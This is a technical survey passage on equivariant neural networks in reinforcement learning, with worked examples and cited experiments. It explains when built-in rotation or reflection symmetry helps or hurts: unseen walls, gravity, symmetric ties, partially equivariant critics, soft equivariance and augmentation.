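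ψ(Ts, Ta, Kz) = K ψ(s, a, z).

In the corridor with one feature per cell, shifting the scene three cells to the right moves each feature three places along the list, so a trip from cell 5 to cell 8 becomes a copy of the trained trip from cell 2 to cell 5. The predicted value of stepping right from cell 5 rises from 0 to 8.1, which includes the reward for arriving on the third step and for staying at the goal afterwards. A trip from cell 0 to cell 8 is still not covered, because no trained trip was longer than five cells.

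Symmetry helps less in the two-item grid. If A and B behave identically, swapping them turns the trained weights (1, 0) into (0, 1), and rescaling adds all positive multiples of both. Neither operation produces (1, −1), so the agent still needs policy improvement to find the detour.

The skill-discovery method of Chang and colleagues has the same structure, since its reward is the change in equivariant features multiplied by a skill z. They prove that if the dynamics, starting states, skill distribution and distance measure are all symmetric, at least one optimal solution has an equivariant policy. Restricting the search to symmetric solutions therefore doesn't lower the best achievable score on their training objective.

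The weights w must transform along with the scene. If a robot is always rewarded for moving east, rotating the robot and its surroundings by 90 degrees changes which movements earn a reward. Only transformations that leave w unchanged, or multiply it by a positive number, remain symmetries of that task, so different tasks in the same environment can have different symmetries. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning of Drone Aerobatics by Exploiting Geometric Symmetries* (2026) describes this problem for a drone that learns several manoeuvres, each with its own rewards, and warns that a strictly equivariant network may be too restrictive to learn them all.

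## When the task lacks the symmetry built into the network

A network with quarter-turn symmetry that heads straight for a goal in the east must also head straight for a goal in the north. If a wall blocks the way north and the network has no information about the wall, training cannot correct the northward move without spoiling the eastward one. The harm depends on how often the symmetry contradicts the task. Giving the network more information about the scene can sometimes remove the contradiction.

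### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, classified built-in symmetries as correct, incorrect or extrinsic. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, then applied this classification to one input and one transformation at a time. In the table, x is an input that occurs in the task, f(x) is the right answer, and T is a transformation built into the network.

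| Equivariance | Condition | Example with quarter-turns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Tx also occurs, and f(Tx) = T f(x) | Goals lie in every direction on an open floor |
| Incorrect | Tx also occurs, but f(Tx) ≠ T f(x) | Goals lie in every direction, but an unseen wall blocks the way north |
| Extrinsic | Tx never occurs | Every goal lies to the east |

A network's built-in symmetry can be correct, incorrect or extrinsic, depending on the input. Wang, Zhu and colleagues give the example of a digit classifier whose output stays the same when the image is rotated by 180 degrees. This symmetry is correct for 0, which looks the same upside down, and incorrect for 6, which becomes a 9. It is extrinsic for 4, because an upside-down 4 is not a digit.

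Whether a symmetry is correct, incorrect or extrinsic depends on which inputs occur, and the theory from 2023 assumes that the same inputs occur in training and in use. Out-of-range goals break that assumption. If every training goal lies to the east, quarter-turn symmetry is extrinsic during training. When a user later asks for a goal in the north, the symmetry is correct if the floor is open and incorrect if a wall is in the way. The training data can be identical in both cases, so a low training error is no evidence that the symmetry will hold for the new goals.

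### Lower bounds on the error

An equivariant network's output for one input determines its outputs for the rest of that input's orbit, so the network has one free choice per orbit. We can check whether a single choice suits the whole orbit by undoing the transformation T in each correct output f(Tx), which gives T⁻¹f(Tx). If the task has this symmetry, these aligned outputs are all the same.

When the network picks from a list of options, its best choice is the most common aligned answer, and it gets the rest of the orbit wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues prove that

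error rate ≥ Σ p(O) × (1 − m(O)).

The sum runs over the orbits O, p(O) is the probability that an input falls in O, and m(O) is the share of that probability on inputs with the most common answer in O. Their proof covers labels that stay the same under the transformation, but the reasoning also works for moves once we align them.

When the output is a vector, such as a movement, the best shared answer is the average of the aligned answers, provided the transformations preserve lengths, as rotations and reflections do. The remaining error is the variance V(O), the average squared distance of the aligned answers from their mean:

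mean squared error ≥ Σ p(O) × V(O).

The bounds describe the error of the best equivariant function, so a real network can do worse. In one test, Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained equivariant networks on randomly generated functions that lacked the symmetry. The networks' error averaged 1.001 times the bound.

Wang, Park and colleagues had proved a simpler version for orbits whose members are all equally likely, and tested it on pairs of pictures of three toy ducks. In the second picture, all the ducks had turned by the same multiple of 45°, and the network had to predict the angle. Turning both pictures together doesn't change this angle, so the network's answer should be invariant. The researchers then made the symmetry incorrect by reversing the sign of the correct answer whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one.

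Changing the sign makes no difference to turns of 0° and 180°, two of the eight possible answers. For the other six, half of the rotated copies now have one sign and half have the other, so an invariant network can get at most half of those copies right. Its accuracy is therefore at most 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. Its accuracy in the experiment matched this limit, and an ordinary network did better.

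The bounds can be too pessimistic if transformed copies are less alike than the designer assumes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a network that ignores quarter-turns and reflections to read printed digits. It recognised 63% of sixes and 76% of nines, compared with 95% and 96% for an ordinary network. If an upside-down 6 were identical to a 9, the symmetric network's average for the two digits could not exceed 50%. The researchers suggest that it exceeded this limit because the two shapes differ slightly in some fonts.

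### An unseen wall

Suppose an agent starts at the centre of a room. Its goal is equally likely to be three metres east, north, west or south. A wall stands between the start and the northern goal. It extends farther east than west, so the best route to that goal begins with a step west. The network has quarter-turn symmetry, and its only input is the goal's position relative to the agent.

The table gives the correct first move for each goal. In the last column, the first coordinate points towards the goal and the second points to the left of an agent facing the goal.

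| Goal | Right first move | Move in the agent's frame |
|---|---|---|
| East | east | (1, 0) |
| North | west | (0, 1) |
| West | west | (1, 0) |
| South | south | (1, 0) |

The four goals form a single orbit, so the network must give the same answer in the agent's frame for all of them. If it can choose only between the two listed moves, going straight ahead is better, but it is wrong in a quarter of cases.

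If the network can output any vector, the best shared answer is the average, (0.75, 0.25). The squared distance from this vector is 0.125 to (1, 0) and 1.125 to (0, 1), so the mean squared error is (3 × 0.125 + 1.125)/4 = 0.375. An ordinary network with the same input could get all four moves right, because it can learn a separate response to the northern goal.

The averaged answer points about 18° to the left of every goal, so the agent veers off course on the open floor and still walks into the wall. When the agent chooses between two moves, the error affects only the northern goal.

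The minimum error is smaller when contradictions are rarer. If a fraction q of the cases require the detour, and q is at most a half, the error rate is at least q and the mean squared error is at least 2q(1 − q). When one case in a hundred requires the detour, these minimums are 1% and about 0.02.

These bounds apply to single moves, and the share of completed trips can be higher or lower. An agent that always heads 18° to the left of its goal will still reach it across an open floor, by a slightly longer path, but one that keeps heading straight into a wall will never arrive.

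### Adding the wall to the state

If the network also receives the wall's position, a quarter-turn can rotate the wall along with the agent and the goal. The rotated wall then blocks the rotated move, so the task again meets the conditions for group invariance.

The four cases no longer share an orbit, because no rotation of the whole scene turns one into another. For an agent facing its goal, the wall is ahead for a goal in the north, to the left for one in the east, to the right for one in the west, and behind for one in the south. The network can therefore learn a different move for each case, and both lower bounds fall to zero.

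The room and its physics have not changed, so the symmetry depends on both the task and how it is described. We can't say whether "navigation" is symmetric under rotation until we know what the state includes and what the rotation does to each part of it.

Including the wall in the input also means that each demonstration covers fewer scenes. Without the wall, one eastern demonstration determined the move for all four goals, and one of those moves was wrong. With the wall included, the same demonstration covers only scenes with a wall to the left of the route. The agent needs other data to learn what to do about a wall ahead, but a single demonstration in any of the four directions would cover the other three.

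### Gravity

A network that receives only the state of a legged robot's body and is equivariant to every rotation has the wrong symmetry, because gravity always points down. *Subequivariant Graph Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2023) treats gravity much like the wall, adding its direction to the input as an arrow alongside the positions and velocities of the robot's limbs. The network combines the arrows into an output in a way that depends on their inner products, which stay the same when everything rotates together.

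Such a network would respond correctly if gravity rotated with the robot. Since gravity always points down, the useful symmetries are again those that keep the vertical fixed. Chen and colleagues also include an arrow towards the target, so a robot that has learned to walk towards a target in one direction can do the same in any other horizontal direction. They add the height of each limb above the ground as a separate number, because the robot's distance from the floor affects how it should move. *Subequivariant Reinforcement Learning in 3D Multi-Entity Physical Environments* (2024) applies the same restriction to scenes with several agents and objects.

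### Joint limits

Suppose a robot's shoulder can turn from −90° to 90°, and the robot has learned to reach a goal at 80°. Rotating the arm and the goal by 45° would put both at 125°, beyond the shoulder's limit. The designer could remove this contradiction by adding the limits to the state and rotating them too. But the rotated state would describe a robot with its base mounted at a different angle. If the base never moves, that state never occurs, so the symmetry is extrinsic and gives this robot no new goals.

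Even within its limits, a jointed robot may gain little from spatial symmetry. *Can Euclidean Symmetry be Leveraged in Reinforcement Learning and Planning?* (2023) explains that shifts and rotations leave a robot's internal constraints unchanged, so they do not simplify that part of the problem. In *Equivariant Action Sampling for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Zhao, Howell and colleagues (2024) compare a moving point with a two-joint arm. Rotation symmetry reduces the point's two coordinates to one, its distance from the centre. It removes only one of the six numbers in the arm's state, because turning the whole arm leaves the elbow angle unchanged.

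### Instructions that name a direction

The instruction "push the red cube to the left" means the same thing after a mirror reflection of the table. A mirror-equivariant policy that pushes the cube left in the original scene must push it right in the reflected one.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that learned from 400 demonstrations. In some episodes it had to stack a triangle on a cube, a task for which reflection is a correct symmetry. In the others it had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, which makes reflection an incorrect symmetry. If a fraction c of the episodes are stacking, the bound limits an equivariant policy's success rate to 0.5 + 0.5c, because a policy that sorts a scene correctly must sort its reflection incorrectly. As the researchers varied c, the equivariant policy stayed close to this limit, while the ordinary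 policy's success rate remained fairly stable.

As with gravity, a designer could replace the word "left" with an arrow that points to the intended side and is mirrored along with the scene. A mirror-equivariant policy that has learned to push the cube along the arrow could then do so whether the arrow points left or right.

### When extrinsic symmetry helps

A tilted camera usually makes rotation symmetry extrinsic. Rotating the image does not produce the camera's view of a rotated scene, and the camera never takes the rotated image, so the symmetry does not force the network to give a wrong answer.

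Wang, Park and colleagues tested such a symmetry on five simulated tasks where a robot arm pulled, pushed or picked up blocks, opened a drawer, or put a block in a bowl. A fixed camera viewed the scene from an angle. The equivariant agent did better than all four alternatives, with slightly fewer weights (2.29 million, against 2.34 to 2.46 million). It also did better when the researchers converted the pictures into overhead views with gaps where objects had hidden parts of the scene.

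They then changed the camera's angle in steps from 90°, which is straight down, to 15°. The equivariant agent's performance fell as the camera tilted, with the largest drop between 30° and 15°. The ordinary agent did about equally well at most angles and improved at low angles on the pulling and pushing tasks. The researchers suggest that a lower camera shows the gripper's height more clearly.

In the duck experiment too, the equivariant network did better than the ordinary one when tilted views or other changes to the pictures made the symmetry extrinsic, especially with little training data. In seven simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, the equivariant agent also learned faster, although the chequered floor and starry background broke the symmetry. When the camera was rolled or tilted further in some of these tasks, both agents still performed well in most cases, and the equivariant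 agent's small lead was not significant.

To compare this with an incorrect symmetry, the researchers randomly reflected the robot's camera image at every step, flipping it left to right with a probability of one half and top to bottom with the same probability. The correct action did not change, but the network's symmetry required it to reflect the action along with the image. The equivariant agent could barely learn, while the ordinary agent still learned a useful policy.

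These experiments show faster learning on scenes like those in training, but not that the coverage rule holds with a tilted camera. The rule applies only when the image of a rotated scene is in the orbit of a training image, which is generally not the case when the camera is tilted. Success at an untrained orientation then depends on how well the network generalizes beyond its exact symmetry.

### When extrinsic symmetry hurts

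Wang, Zhu and colleagues changed their sorting task so that the two sides of the table had different shades of grey. They divided the shades into ten ranges and used the odd-numbered ranges on the left and the even-numbered on the right. Reflecting a picture puts the wrong shades on each side, so the symmetry is extrinsic because reflected pictures never occur in the task.

In principle, a mirror-equivariant policy could now succeed every time, because the shades identify the sides, but it succeeded in 71.5% of trials, against 99.5% for an ordinary network. The ordinary network could tell left from right by position alone, whereas the equivariant one had to learn which shades belonged to which side. Adding missing information to the state therefore helps most when the network can easily extract it. An arrow would probably have been easier to use than ten ranges of grey.

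Their simplest example has four points, two from one class above a horizontal plane and two from another below it. A linear classifier can separate the classes by height. If we require the classifier to ignore reflections in the plane, it cannot use height and has to rely on horizontal position, even though the reflected points never occur in the data. Seen from above, each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. No straight line separates the classes, so the classifier gets at most three points right.

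The tilted-camera tasks differ because the network rarely needs to distinguish a picture from its rotated copy, and if it did see such a copy, the rotated action would be approximately right. In the sorting task, the matching action for the reflected picture would be wrong. A reasonable first check on an extrinsic symmetry is therefore to ask what the right action would be in the transformed scene. Wang, Zhu and colleagues leave a general theory of when such a symmetry helps or hurts to future work.

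Many real cases are less extreme, because an input and its transformed copy both occur but one is more common. *To Augment or Not to Augment* (2025) calls this distributional symmetry breaking and notes that it is hard to measure without domain knowledge.

### Obstacles exactly in the way

An equivariant policy can also fail on a task that has the right symmetry. Suppose a round pillar stands exactly between an agent and its goal. Reflecting the scene in the line from the agent to the goal leaves it unchanged, so equivariance requires π(x) = Tπ(x), where T is the reflection. The agent's move must be its own mirror image, so the agent can only go forwards, go backwards or stay still. A deterministic mirror-equivariant policy therefore cannot steer around the pillar, even though passing it on the left and passing it on the right are equally good.

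This follows because the output of an equivariant function must have at least as much symmetry as its input. Xie and Smidt (2024) illustrate this general rule in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* with the energy curve x⁴ − 2x² + 1, which is lowest at x = −1 and x = 1. A mirror-equivariant network that has to output one of these points instead returns their average, 0, which is the top of the hill between them. Similarly, if half the demonstrations pass the pillar on the left and half on the right, their average has no sideways movement.

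The theorem about optimal policies still holds, because the equivariant policy it guarantees can choose actions at random, as Ravindran and Barto's lifted policy did on the diagonal of their gridworld.

A deterministic symmetric policy can stay trapped for a long time in states that reflection leaves unchanged. Abreu, Reis and Lau (2023), in *Addressing imperfect symmetry*, call these states neutral and explain that the policy leads from one to another unless the environment disturbs it. For example, a humanoid robot in a perfectly symmetric pose cannot start walking with its left foot, because the same rule would also require it to start with its right. It can jump with both feet, but it lands in another neutral state.

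Exact ties are rare in the physical world, but Abreu and colleagues point out that the problem also affects nearby states, because a network's output usually changes gradually. The agent's move from one millimetre left of the line must mirror its move from one millimetre right of it. The sideways part of the move must pass through zero between these positions, so it is likely to be small at both, and the agent may hit the pillar before it has moved far enough aside.

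### Supplying a missing reason to choose

*Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) describes two ways to interpret a tie. The input may lack the information needed to break it, or several answers may be equally valid. As an example of the first, if the floor to the right of the pillar is slippery, the agent should go left, and the best fix is to include the slippery patch in the state.

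If the designer does not know how the task breaks the symmetry, a more flexible network can learn this from data. *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (2023) starts with equivariant weights and lets them diverge during training. When the network learns to turn a square into a rectangle, its weights lose their quarter-turn symmetry but can keep the half-turn symmetry that the two shapes share.

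*Asymmetry Tunneling Beyond Adaptive Equivariance Relaxation* (Jeong, Jang and Kim, 2026) instead leaves the equivariant network intact and adds an unconstrained path beside it. Across five benchmarks, the extra path sometimes captured departures from the symmetry and sometimes contributed nothing. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) reports more consistent gains from giving networks an explicit reference frame, on tasks including segmentation and regression.

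Flexible weights do not solve the pillar problem when both sides are equally good. Xie and Smidt explain that data with equal numbers of left and right detours are themselves symmetric, so training on them does not favor either side. Relaxing the symmetry also removes the guarantee that the network will respond correctly to transformed inputs.

### Choosing between equally good answers

A policy that chooses at random can be symmetric even though each choice is not. *Augmenting learning using symmetry in a biologically-inspired domain* (2019) defines a symmetric policy as one that gives an action in a state the same probability as the mirrored action in the mirrored state. At the pillar, such a policy can go left or right with equal probability. After one step to the side, the scene is no longer symmetric, and the policy can continue around that side.

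The distribution of actions needs a separate peak for each detour, but many policies predict one average action and add random noise around it. At an exact tie between detours, the average still points at the pillar, so most sampled moves may too.

Xie and Smidt put the random choice into the input instead. In the pillar example, the program could supply an arrow that points left or right with equal probability, and the network could learn to pass the pillar on that side. Reflecting the scene and the arrow together reflects the move, so the network remains equivariant. The set of possible arrows must also rotate with the scene, so that the method works the same way at every orientation.

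Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking*, produce the extra input by applying a randomly chosen transformation to a learned vector. On generating graphs, they report scores of 129.7 for the original model, 126.5 with added noise and 30.3 with their method, where lower is better. They did not test control policies. A robot would also have to stick to its choice, since drawing a new arrow at every step could send it back and forth in front of the pillar.

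Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, propose a weaker condition called relaxed equivariance, which allows a symmetric input to have a less symmetric output. Xie and Smidt object that this method gives no way to sample all the valid outputs. This limitation matters less for a robot that needs only one route around the pillar than for a system that must generate every valid output.

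Another fix is for networks that learn symmetry from a training penalty instead of having it built in. Abreu and colleagues measure how far each state is from its mirror image, relative to the usual variation in each coordinate. If the distance is below a chosen threshold, they switch off the penalty for that state. The policy can then learn to favour one side in nearly symmetric states, while the penalty still encourages symmetry elsewhere.

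Planners that compare randomly sampled actions often break ties by accident, because a finite sample rarely contains the exact mirror image of every action. Zhao, Howell and colleagues remove this asymmetry by adding the transformed copies of each sampled action. Near the pillar, the sample then contains matching left and right detours with equal scores. The planner must pick one at random, because averaging the two would again send the agent straight ahead.

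## How a local violation spreads through value learning, and how to contain it

In reinforcement learning, an unseen wall can cause errors far beyond the move that runs into it. An agent learns a state's value from the values of the states that follow it, so an error in one place changes the value of every state from which the agent expects to pass through that place.

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a hall, and its goal is equally often at the east and west ends. Crossing a wet patch on the western side carries a penalty of 0.5, and the eastern side is dry. The critic has mirror symmetry and receives only the positions of the agent and the goal, so it must give mirror-image states the same value. The best it can do is predict a penalty of 0.25 on each side.

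With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's estimate is wrong by 0.25 just before the patch and by about 0.23 ten steps earlier. The same errors appear on the eastern side, which has no patch. Only the states between the patch and the goal keep their correct values.

These errors can change the agent's route. If a detour around the patch reduces reward by 0.1, the agent takes it on both sides, which is correct in the west but unnecessary in the east. If the detour reduces reward by 0.3, the agent takes it on neither side and loses 0.5 in the west.

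### The symmetrized task

Chang and colleagues analyse this spread in their paper on partially equivariant reinforcement learning. They compare the real task with a symmetrized one, in which every reward and every transition probability is an average over the transformations T in the group:

R_E(s, a) = average of R(Ts, Ta)

P_E(s′ | s, a) = average of P(Ts′ | Ts, Ta).

Here the state s includes the goal. The result is always a group-invariant task. In the hall, averaging gives a penalty of 0.25 on each side, which matches the critic's compromise.

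Two numbers measure the mismatch at each state-action pair. ε_R is the difference between the real and the averaged reward, and ε_P is the share of probability that the averaging moves from one next state to another. For example, if a wall blocks a step north but the three rotated copies of that step are free, the wall causes a mismatch at all four steps. Each step succeeds with probability 3/4 in the symmetrized task, so ε_P is 3/4 at the blocked step and 1/4 at each free one.

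The next step is to find how much a mismatch changes a single Bellman update. The rewards differ by ε_R. Moving a share ε_P of the probability changes the expected next value by at most ε_P times the gap between the highest and lowest possible values, which is 2V_max if no value is larger than V_max in size. The one-step error is therefore at most

δ(s, a) = ε_R(s, a) + 2γ V_max ε_P(s, a).

Now let D be the largest difference between the optimal values of the two tasks, and let δ_max be the largest one-step error anywhere. At any state-action pair, the difference has two sources. The current step contributes at most δ_max, and the values of the next states, which differ by at most D, contribute at most γD after discounting. So D ≤ δ_max + γD, which gives

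D ≤ δ_max / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100 times the one-step error. In the grid worlds that Chang and colleagues use for their experiments, each step has a penalty of 0.01 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. A one-step error of 0.01, the same size as the step penalty, could therefore distort a value by up to 1 in the worst case, which is the entire reward for reaching the goal.

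### How loose the bound is

This is an upper bound, and the actual error is often far smaller. The error reaches the bound if the agent meets the full mismatch at every step forever, always in the same direction. If the agent meets a mismatch of 0.01 only once, ten steps ahead, its value is wrong by about 0.009. For the wet patch, the bound allows an error of 25, but the actual error never exceeds 0.25.

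Mismatches in the transition probabilities make the bound even looser. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) studies a standard bound of the same form, which compares the values of one policy in two slightly different tasks. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so values lie between 0 and 100. If 1% of the probability is misplaced at each step, the standard bound allows an error of 99, when the largest possible error is 100.

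The standard bound is loose because it adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr apply the 1% only to probability that earlier steps have not already misplaced, which lowers the bound to about 50. They also prove that the bound cannot be lowered further, using an example in which an agent earns 1 at every step and never leaves its state. In the inaccurate version of the task, the agent has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a second state, where it stays and earns nothing.

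The bound of Chang and colleagues is therefore uninformative about the size of the error when a wall has an ε_P of 3/4, but it does establish that the error disappears when the mismatch does.

A wrong value also doesn't always lead to a wrong action. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the inaccurate task loses at most twice the value error in the real task, and it may lose nothing.

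Chang and colleagues illustrate the spread in a grid world. They rotate the goal by 90°, leave the obstacles in place, and compare the optimal values of matching cells. The values differ most near the obstacles, but they also differ in the open cells around them. An equivariant agent trained there chose poor moves in some cells. The researchers made the agent's movements partly random to intensify the effect, so this example is a strong case.

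### Switching between two critics

They propose using the symmetry only where it holds. They define a partially group-invariant task, which blends the rewards and probabilities of the real and symmetrized tasks. The weight on the real task, λ(s, a), ranges from 0 to 1. The value error is then at most the largest value of (1 − λ)δ, divided by 1 − γ, so it is zero if λ is 1 wherever the two tasks differ.

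The agent does not know where the mismatches are, so it uses its stored experience to learn two models that predict the outcome of each action, one equivariant and one unconstrained. Their predictions match on open floor. At a hidden wall, the unconstrained model learns that a step into the wall always fails, while the equivariant model has to give the same chance of failure to all rotated copies of that step.

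The program labels unusually large disagreements as violations and trains a third network, the gate, to recognise them. The gate then selects either an equivariant critic or an ordinary one to score the action. A similar switch, which depends only on the state, selects between an equivariant policy and an ordinary one. It tends to choose the ordinary policy if any of several candidate actions looks suspect.

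The designer has to decide how large a disagreement counts as a violation. The method worked better on one simulated robot when only the most extreme disagreements counted, and on another when a large share did. Chang and colleagues conclude that the designer needs only a rough idea of how common violations are.

The bound concerns the optimal values of the blended task, but the two critics may be unable to represent those values, as the wet patch shows. Five steps before the patch, the floor is the same on both sides, so the models make the same predictions and the gate selects the equivariant critic. That critic has to give the two sides the same value, although the agent will soon incur a penalty of 0.5 in the west and none in the east. Switching critics can correct a choice made at the edge of the patch, but a detour that must begin several steps earlier still depends on that compromise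 value. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well the method works.

### Grid worlds with hidden obstacles

The first experiments used a 15-by-15 grid with quarter-turn symmetry. The agent received only its own coordinates and the goal's, so it could not observe the obstacles. Chang and colleagues compared five agents: an ordinary one, a strictly equivariant one, two with softened symmetry, and their own. All five were built on deep Q-learning, a standard method for tasks with a few discrete moves.

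Without obstacles, the agent with the switch learned to rely on the equivariant critic and matched the strictly equivariant agent. As the number of obstacles rose to 40, the strictly equivariant agent's performance fell much faster than the others'. The agent with softened symmetry did only slightly better than the ordinary agent. The agent with the switch did best at every number of obstacles, and its lead grew as obstacles were added.

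The collapse of strict symmetry is understandable, because each obstacle also affects the rotated copies of its cell. If 40 obstacles are scattered at random over the 225 cells, on average a little over half the cells contain an obstacle or are a rotated copy of a cell that does.

In a second version, the agent could pass through half the obstacles but lost 0.5 reward each time, so part of the violation was in the rewards. The agent with the switch again did best, with layouts of both 10 and 30 obstacles. In a third version, with 40 obstacles, each move went in the intended direction only 65% of the time. The strictly equivariant agent did reasonably well in this version. Chang and colleagues explain that random slips sometimes carried it past an obstacle, which partly hid the violation. The agent with the switch still learned fastest and earned the most reward.

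### Walking, swimming and reaching

For simulated robots, the researchers used soft actor-critic, a standard method for continuous movements. They averaged the results of eight training runs for each of the first three tasks in the table and five for each of the others.

| Task | Built-in symmetry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | front-back reflection, approximate | The switch learned fastest, but the ordinary agent finished slightly higher |
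| Ant (four-legged robot) | cycling the four legs | The switch learned fastest and finished highest |
| Swimmer (jointed swimmer) | left-right reflection, nearly exact | The strictly equivariant agent and one of the softened agents finished highest, with the switch slightly below |
| Fetch Reach (hand to a point) | rotations in three dimensions | The switch, strict symmetry and one form of softening did about equally well |
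| UR5e Reach (hand to a position and orientation) | rotations in three dimensions | Strict symmetry and one form of softening became unstable or collapsed, and the switch finished highest |

The results fit the idea that the switch is most useful when a symmetry holds in some places and fails in others. On Swimmer, where almost nothing breaks the symmetry, the switch brought no benefit. On UR5e Reach, the arm can hit itself or the floor, and in some poses it temporarily cannot move in certain directions. The agent with the switch handled this by relying more on its ordinary networks.

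The Fetch Reach results are weaker evidence that detecting violations helps, because in a separate comparison on that task, a fixed half-and-half blend of the two critics did about as well as the learned switch. Using the gate's output as a continuous blending weight failed completely on Fetch Reach and did worse than the hard switch on Ant.

The method also needs more computation because it trains several extra networks. If something breaks the symmetry almost everywhere, as gravity does when the group includes tipping the scene over, the agent mostly uses its ordinary networks and gains little.

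None of these experiments held out a region of goals. The walking and swimming tasks have no goal input, and the reaching tasks drew a new random target every episode. The results show how well agents learn when a symmetry fails in places, but they do not measure performance on goals outside the training range.

### Softening the symmetry everywhere

An older approach relaxes the symmetry throughout the network instead of looking for the places where it fails. *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* (Finzi, Benton and Wilson, 2021) gives each layer two sets of weights, one equivariant and one unconstrained, and adds their outputs. Training penalizes large unconstrained weights much more heavily than large equivariant ones, so the network fits as much of the data as it can with the equivariant weights and uses the unconstrained weights for the rest.

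Suppose fitting the data requires weights of 5 and 1 on the two outputs of the mirror-symmetric layer described earlier. The equivariant part can supply 2 and −2, and the unconstrained part has to supply the remaining 3 and 3. With the settings that Finzi and colleagues used in their first experiments, the penalty is 9 for the unconstrained part and less than 0.0001 for the equivariant part. The network will use the unconstrained weights only if they improve its predictions enough to outweigh this penalty.

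Finzi and colleagues tested this on two physics problems, including predicting the motion of a double pendulum. When the symmetry was exact, the softened network predicted almost as well as a strictly equivariant one. When wind partly broke the pendulum's symmetry, the softened network did better than both the strict and the ordinary networks. When they deliberately built in the wrong symmetry group, it matched the ordinary network, while the strict network failed.

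They then used softened networks for both the policy and the critic of simulated robots. Learning became more efficient on all the robots except a humanoid, where training became unstable. Softening the policy alone helped little. In a separate test, the networks predicted a robot's movements over 100 steps. Compared with an ordinary network, the softened one reduced the error from 3.9% to 2.75% for Swimmer but increased it from 16% to 20% for Ant, so even a soft preference for symmetry can make predictions less accurate.

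*Approximate Equivariance in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) presents agents for tasks with only approximate symmetry, built with the relaxed convolutions described in the previous section. In simulated control and stock trading, these agents matched strictly equivariant ones when the symmetry was exact and did better when it was approximate.

Chang and colleagues argue that relaxing a symmetry everywhere loses some of its benefit where it holds. Their experiments generally support this but do not directly test the relaxed convolutions. For the simulated robots, the researchers replaced those convolutions with a simpler design that multiplies each output of an equivariant layer by a learned number. The collapse on UR5e Reach is therefore evidence against the simpler design and may not apply to the original.

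Newer designs let the user choose how far to relax the symmetry. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) reports that its method stayed closer to the symmetry than residual pathways did at various degrees of softness, and achieved better combined accuracy. Residual pathways also roughly double the size of a network. These comparisons used image classification, so they don't show how the newer method would affect an agent that learns values.

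### What relaxation does to unseen goals

For a goal outside the training range, the coverage rule needs both the network and the task to have the symmetry. Relaxation weakens the network's symmetry. Suppose a policy's movement for a trained pair is wrong by at most e, and its movement for the rotated pair differs from the rotated version of that first movement by at most η. If the task has the symmetry, the error for the rotated pair is at most e + η. In a strictly equivariant network, η is zero, so the error does not grow. In a relaxed network, the unconstrained weights can add error at goals where no training example corrects them.

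A designer can measure η for a new goal without knowing the right action, by giving the network the original and the rotated pair and comparing its outputs. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026) cautions that a small measured departure from symmetry applies only to the inputs and transformations tested. The measurement also concerns only the network, so a policy with an η of zero can still walk into a wall that breaks the task's symmetry.

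In the study of three-dimensional point clouds, Wang measured how much worse predictions are at unseen orientations when the symmetry constraint is soft rather than strict. Wang trained three networks to predict movement from a narrow range of orientations. One was strictly equivariant, one was unconstrained, and the third was penalized for departures from symmetry. The penalty used rotations that Wang's program had discovered from data. All three networks received the same exactly equivariant description of the scene, so only the prediction step differed.

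| Prediction network | Error at the worst unseen orientation | Ratio to the error at trained orientations |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 1.02 | 2.25 |
| Free with symmetry penalty | 0.63 | 1.09 |
| Strictly equivariant | 0.30 | 1.00 |

An error of 1 is no better than predicting no change. The penalty made the error nearly uniform across orientations, but the error was still more than twice that of the strict network. Part of the improvement in the ratio came from a higher error at the trained orientations. The results come from a single training run, and Wang chose the strength of the penalty by its performance at the unseen orientations, so the results probably overstate how well the method works. When the penalty covered rotations about only one axis, it reduced the error by 46% for unseen rotations about that axis and by 17% for other unseen rotations.

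Chang and colleagues' switch has a different weakness, because the gate must predict whether the task's symmetry holds in places the agent has never visited. If the agent trains only on goals in the east and never goes north, its data are the same whether the northern floor is open or blocked, so the gate cannot distinguish the two cases.

Comparing the two models directly at the northern positions would not show whether the symmetry holds there. The free model has no data from the north, so it may disagree with the equivariant model even on open floor. The ordinary critic is not a safe alternative, because it has not learned about the north either. Switching to it would replace a prediction that may be right with one that no data supports.

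The agent can detect some violations if it has visited the new region while pursuing other goals. A wall blocks a step whatever the goal is, so an agent that wandered north on its way east would have a record of the blocked step. Pinneri and colleagues' method for learning valid shifts also relies on movement data from places that were never goals. In the grid worlds, the designer would have to leave the goal's coordinates out of the two models' inputs, because otherwise every northern goal would make the input unfamiliar. But movement data cannot reveal a violation in the rewards, such as a penalty that applies only when the goal lies to the north.

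## Built-in symmetry compared with augmentation and more data

To make a robot reach goals in every direction, a designer can build rotation symmetry into its network or use augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on rotated copies of the data. Built-in symmetry is exact for every input, while augmentation is approximate and covers only the rotations in those copies. If the copies cover rotations of up to 30°, a goal that needs a rotation of 45° is still outside the training range.

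Within that range, augmentation can come close to exact symmetry. In the paper on exact equivariance, Wang also trained ordinary networks on copies drawn from the whole symmetry group. Their error on the worst transformations was 1.06 to 1.46 times their error on the original ones. The ratio was about 17 in the point-cloud experiment described earlier, which used no copies.

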